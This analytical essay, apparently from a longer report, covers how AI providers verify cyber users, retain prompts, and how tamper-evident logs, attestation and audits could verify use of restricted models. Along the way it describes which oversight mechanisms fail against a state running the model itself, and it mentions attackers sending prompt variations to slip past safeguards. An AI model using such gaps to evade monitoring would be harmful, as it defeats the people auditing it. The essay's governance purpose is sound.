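Software can match calls to authorization records only if somebody has kept both. The largest providers already check who their cyber users are and store most of what those users type for about a month. They do this to catch customers who misuse the models, and they give outsiders almost no way to verify the records.

### Who is at the keyboard

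Individuals who want OpenAI's models to refuse less security work must show a government ID and log in with a physical security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy off it. OpenAI first set a deadline of 1 September 2026 for the stronger login, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, and later gave existing users until 1 October. Organizations go through a separate review. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts requests only from approved internet addresses, so someone who steals an API key would still need access to the customer's network.

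Both OpenAI and Anthropic have something close to an authorization record. Anthropic issues an approved organization a "grant", which works only in the workspaces the organization assigns it to, according to *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. OpenAI has customers name their access programme in each API request. With GPT-6.1 Terra, requests that omit it get the ordinary safeguards. If OpenAI logs the programme name, an auditor could see which approval each call relied on. But these approvals cover a type of work rather than specific targets, so the auditor would still have to find out whether the customer was entitled to test a particular system.

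The contract terms in OpenAI's *Solicită acces la Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Romanian version of its application form, make a customer responsible for everything anyone does with the customer's approved accounts and keys. The customer may not share them with outsiders and must report suspected misuse. These terms help settle who is liable for misuse, but they don't show who typed a request.

Identity checks can also fail. In 2026, OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts, and asked their owners to apply again. An auditor would want to know how those accounts were used before they lost access.

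### Thirty days of prompts

OpenAI keeps API users' prompts and answers for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for every Mythos and Fable model so far. Google has separate terms for its most capable models.

| Models | What the company stores | How long | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Prompts, answers and results of automatic checks | Up to 30 days | Customers OpenAI approves |
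| Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | All prompts and answers | At least 30 days | Some customers, temporarily |
| Google's ordinary models | Prompts connected with suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement |
| Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails | Prompts and answers, inside the customer's own environment | Up to 30 days | Master-agreement customers avoid only human review |
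| Designated Anthropic and OpenAI models on Google's cloud | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Customers the model's maker approves |

Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* once allowed 60 days for the designated models, but the version last updated on 30 July 2026 allows 30.

The companies keep prompts because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says it needs context over time.

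Thirty days is enough for that purpose but too short for an audit. In the running example, the auditor arrives on day 40. If the operator deletes each call after 30 days, she finds nothing from the first nine days, and the calls from day 10 are about to be deleted. The operator should keep the text until the audit is over, which might mean 60 days after the authorization ends.

Some customers leave no stored text. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* normally requires text to be retained, but it waives this for organizations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos. On Amazon's Bedrock service, Anthropic currently admits only these exempt organizations, because the programme normally requires people to review flagged calls and Bedrock doesn't support this yet.

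OpenAI can withdraw an exemption for a particular model after giving the customer written notice. Depending on the arrangement, OpenAI then either keeps the content encrypted and inaccessible to its staff, or lets staff read what its software flags.

Amazon Web Services had a stricter control in June 2026. It blocked every request to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unless the customer had turned on data sharing with the provider. An operator could use the same method to block any call it couldn't log.

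### What an outsider can check

Customers can check a little of what providers record. They can compare the token count returned with each answer against their bill. Eligible Anthropic customers can also get a log of access to their data. Anthropic says it uses a "tamper-proof" log, which reviewers can't change, to record every time a reviewer opens a stored conversation. That log would not show an employee using the model, and the customer has to trust whoever administers the log.

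The public gets less information. Anthropic publishes security certifications, which show that an outside firm examined its controls at some point but not which calls took place. Anthropic and Google also sign parts of a model's reasoning so their own servers can recognize those parts when a customer sends them back. Outsiders can't use these signatures to trace where an answer came from.

None of the retention terms provides for a published root, a witness or an inclusion proof, so an outsider can't use these records to confirm any of the four parts of the claim. A customer that keeps its own copies can check its own calls, but it can't rule out calls by others.

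### Twenty mechanisms and how ready they are

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to govern the use of AI models after training. Six monitor use, seven verify the monitoring, and seven restrict what users can do. It draws on research papers and on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, Amazon, mostly as they stood on 22 May 2026.

| Rating | What it means | Mechanisms |
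|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already sells the underlying technology | 15 |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two or three years of integration | 2 |
| Requires research | Key parts are missing, perhaps for five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | Only an academic idea | 1 |

The fifteen include account identity checks, token counts, rate limits and output filters. Ansari notes that the top rating covers the technology, not the assurance it gives. A regulator would therefore be badly misled by reading "15 of 20 deployable" as "three quarters solved". For example, reporting how a model scored on a test of dangerous abilities counts as deployable because providers can already do it. But no provider in the survey signs the results cryptographically, so a reader has to trust the company that wrote them.

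The verification methods that matter most here did worse. The hardware for attested inference is on sale, but none of the four companies offered attested inference through its model API, so Ansari rated it as near-term. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source prototype, combines attested Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs with verifiable software logs, so integration is under way.

Ansari classed zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers as research because they cost far too much for commercial use. FlashProve keeps the weights secret and is fast enough that this judgment now looks too pessimistic for a restricted model.

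Ansari also rated each mechanism against actors with three levels of resources and in four roles: the developer, the organization that runs the model, the user, and someone who retrains it. Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms were adequate against a user with few resources. Against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, three gave partial protection and the other 17 were inadequate.

Most of the mechanisms are settings on a provider's platform, so a state with its own servers can leave them out. Attestation and signed records of an agent's actions still help somewhat, because the state would have to steal or compromise the signing keys. Ansari gives the third partial rating to rate limits, arguing that a state would need an outside platform to reach commercial scale. That rating seems too high, since a state that wants a few exploits doesn't need commercial scale.

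These are mostly one researcher's judgements. A second person rated seven of the twenty for readiness, agreed on five, and rated the other two one step more cautiously.

### Pricing the running example

A full system would have approvers, a witnessed log, protected servers, an outside auditor and someone to respond to alarms. The customer in the 30-day example makes about 12,900 calls and receives about 26 million tokens, at the earlier rate of 3,000 calls a week and 2,000 tokens per answer. The wages and prices below are round-number assumptions, so the totals are only rough estimates.

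**Approval.** Anthropic aims to make a decision, or ask for more information, within seven business days, up from two in July. Access to Mythos through another company's cloud takes about five more, so a customer might wait twelve business days before its 30 days can start. If three approvers spend an hour each and an analyst spends five hours checking who owns the listed systems, the eight hours of work would cost $800 at $100 an hour.

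**Storage.** The price depends on what the operator keeps. A hashed entry with its signatures fits in about 1 KB, while the scores that Guo and colleagues' audits need take about 1 KB for every token. For a large service, one day's records would be:

- 1,000,000 entries × 1 KB = 1 GB
- 1,000,000,000 tokens × 1 KB = 1 TB

At $23 per terabyte per month, a year's worth of those entries would cost about $8 a month to store, and a year's worth of scores would cost about $8,400 a month. An operator can therefore keep the entries for many years and delete the scores once the deadline for an audit has passed. The customer in the example generates only 13 MB of entries and 26 GB of scores, which together cost about $2 to store for three months.

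**Protected hardware.** Suppose the operator reserves eight GPUs for this customer at $4 an hour each. Over 30 days, or 720 hours, they cost 8 × 720 × $4 = $23,040. If protection slows the GPUs by 10%, the operator needs 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11 times as many to do the same work, which adds about $2,560.

**Audit.** Software can compare every call with the authorization record. If a person also reads one call in a hundred, at ten minutes each, those 129 calls take 21.5 hours and cost $2,150 to review.

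Staffing one monitoring desk day and night takes 168 hours a week, or about five people, allowing for holidays and sick leave. At $200,000 each, they cost $1 million a year. Split among 20 customers, that is about $4,110 each for 30 days.

| Step | Cost for one customer's 30 days |
|---|---|
| Approval | $800 |
| Storage | $2 |
| Protected hardware | $2,560 |
| Audit | $2,150 |
| Monitoring | $4,110 |
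| Total | about $9,600 |

The system adds about 40% to the computing bill, and nearly three quarters of that extra money pays for people. Storage accounts for very little of it, although people tend to raise storage first when they argue about logging.

More customers would share the monitoring desk, but they would also generate more alarms. Two hundred such customers would make about 86,000 calls a day. If the software wrongly flagged one call in a thousand, staff would have 86 false alarms to clear each day. At 15 minutes each, that is more than 21 hours of work, which would leave one desk little time for real misuse.

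The table leaves out the search for calls that never reached the log, which could cost more than all the items in the table combined. Cankaya's ceiling for taps, guards and inspections is 10% of the price of the chips, and the ideal is 1%. For 1,000 chips at $40,000 each, those come to $4 million and $400,000. The operator would also have to pay for writing the server software and for outsiders to inspect it.

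### Emergency access

A power company that discovers an intruder on a Friday evening can't wait seven business days, which would be eleven days in all. It needs a faster route, such as the 24-hour grant suggested earlier, which takes two of the five approvers.

People may come to prefer the emergency route because it is faster. If two approvers can renew a 24-hour grant 29 times, they can authorize 30 days of use without the third signature that a 30-day authorization requires. Under the earlier assumptions, the chance that enough approvers are corrupt is 2.3% when two must sign and 0.12% when three must. A company that routinely used the emergency route would therefore be about twenty times as likely to have enough corrupt approvers as one that followed the ordinary rules.

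This has happened with phone records. Between 2003 and 2005, the FBI sent phone companies more than 700 "exigent letters" requesting customers' records immediately, usually with a promise that a subpoena would follow. The Justice Department's Inspector General found in 2007 that many of the letters were sent when there was no emergency, and that agents often had not requested the promised subpoenas. The phone companies kept supplying the records because the letters looked official and nobody checked whether the subpoenas followed.

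Exceptions written into law can grow too. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 allowed the attorney general to approve emergency surveillance for 24 hours before applying to the court. Congress extended this to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008.

An operator can do several things to keep the exception rare:

- Emergency access may skip an approval but never the log entry.
- Renewing a 24-hour grant takes the full three signatures.
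- An outsider reviews each use within a week, and the customer gets no further emergency grants until the review is finished.
- The operator publishes the number of emergency grants next to the number of ordinary ones.

Better still, the approvers could vet a hospital or power company in advance, agree with it on a list of its systems, and sign an authorization that stays inactive until the customer reports an attack. Switching it on could then be quick, because the slow work would already be done. At OpenAI, an approved organization can already turn on Daybreak for an API project, and the change takes up to about 15 minutes.

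The log can also fail in an emergency. If too few witnesses are online, the protected server could keep answering requests for an hour with fewer signatures and mark those entries for later checking. But an operator could take witnesses offline on purpose, so the rules should cap how many hours a month this is allowed.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act is the closest thing to a general logging law. Article 12 requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used for hiring, policing and running critical infrastructure, to record events automatically. Other articles require providers and the organizations that use these systems to keep the logs for at least six months. These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

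The ability to write exploits doesn't by itself make a model high-risk under the Act. Since August 2025, the makers of the largest general-purpose models have had other duties, such as assessing systemic risks, securing the model and reporting serious incidents. Ansari observes that the thresholds for such duties depend on the computing power used in training. These duties don't require the maker to record individual calls.

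California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their own models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. The law doesn't require a log of that use, so the state would have to rely on the company's account of it.

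At the federal level, companies have made promises instead. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. This carries out the voluntary White House accord they signed in September. The minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Those standards would be a good place to require that copies of the log's roots be kept outside the company.

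An auditor also needs published rules to audit against. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the June executive order gives no public criteria for choosing "trusted partners", and that the same official both sets the test for covered models and applies it. The paper proposes that the standards agency NIST publish criteria based on what a partner does, and that federally funded research centres check the tests. Without published criteria, an auditor could confirm that officials had signed an authorization but not that the customer qualified for it.

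### Why customers and companies resist

Anthropic predicted in a risk report that data retention would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", as Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* notes. Customers had practical reasons to object, because banks, law firms and drug companies work under rules about who may see certain documents, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. These companies may also have to notify all their own customers and rewrite contracts before a new supplier can store their data.

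Both companies responded with systems that let the customer keep the text. With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the text can stay in the customer's cloud account under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software checks for misuse and sends warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, sends OpenAI only the category and severity of each alert, according to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

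These systems move work as well as data to the customer. The customer pays its cloud provider for storage, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer's security team must now handle the alerts. If 20 customers each needed their own round-the-clock desk, they would spend a total of $20 million a year instead of sharing one desk for $1 million, though large banks already have such teams.

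Storing conversations in the customer's account helps an auditor because the operator can no longer quietly rewrite them. But a customer who attacked a system outside its approved list would then hold the evidence, and may be the first to see the alert. The operator could fix this by publishing a commitment to each call before answering it, while the customer keeps the text and must produce it on request. This would cost almost nothing, and it would considerably weaken the privacy objection because the operator wouldn't need to keep readable text.

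The objection is stronger when a government wants to read individual requests. Ansari argues that monitoring them is legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and that it is still unclear how much of this monitoring privacy laws allow.

The operator worries about trade secrets more than the customer does, because a log of internal calls could show rivals which research projects are growing. That is a good reason to hide the log's contents and publish roots at fixed times, but not to withhold the roots entirely.

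Most complaints about speed are about waiting for people to approve requests. Saving and witnessing a log entry took about a second at most in Beshane's and Valsorda's systems, a delay that users would not notice when a model thinks for a minute. A twelve-day wait for approval is much more noticeable, so operators should spend money on approvers before faster logging.

### Governments that refuse a supplier's limits

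Some customers object to the limits themselves. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

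The majority of the judges accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A federal court in California had earlier found that a similar designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

The majority's reasoning matters for every scheme in which the operator can revoke access or stop a call that has no log entry. The government's concern is legitimate, because a supplier that can switch off a model in peacetime can also do so in a war, and so can anyone who breaks into the supplier's systems. But the same control lets a supplier enforce limits on use. For example, OpenAI's terms for government users forbid offensive operations. If OpenAI could neither control the model nor see how it was used, it would have to take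 the agency's word that it complied.

A request can start in one country, go to a company based in a second, and run in a data centre in a third, on chips from a fourth. Each country's government might claim the right to read the log, and the customer's government may not want the others to read it.

A military that refuses outside control will probably ask to run the model on its own machines. It would then be the kind of state operator against which Ansari found no adequate mechanism. The supplier could still deliver server software that writes a tamper-evident log and sends the log's roots to people outside the military's chain of command, such as a court, an inspector general or a legislative committee. These people would not need the power to stop a call to the model, so the arrangement would avoid the Pentagon's objection to a supplier's control. Like the lawyers who audited the FBI,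 they could check the uses the system recorded but would depend on the military to show them any others.
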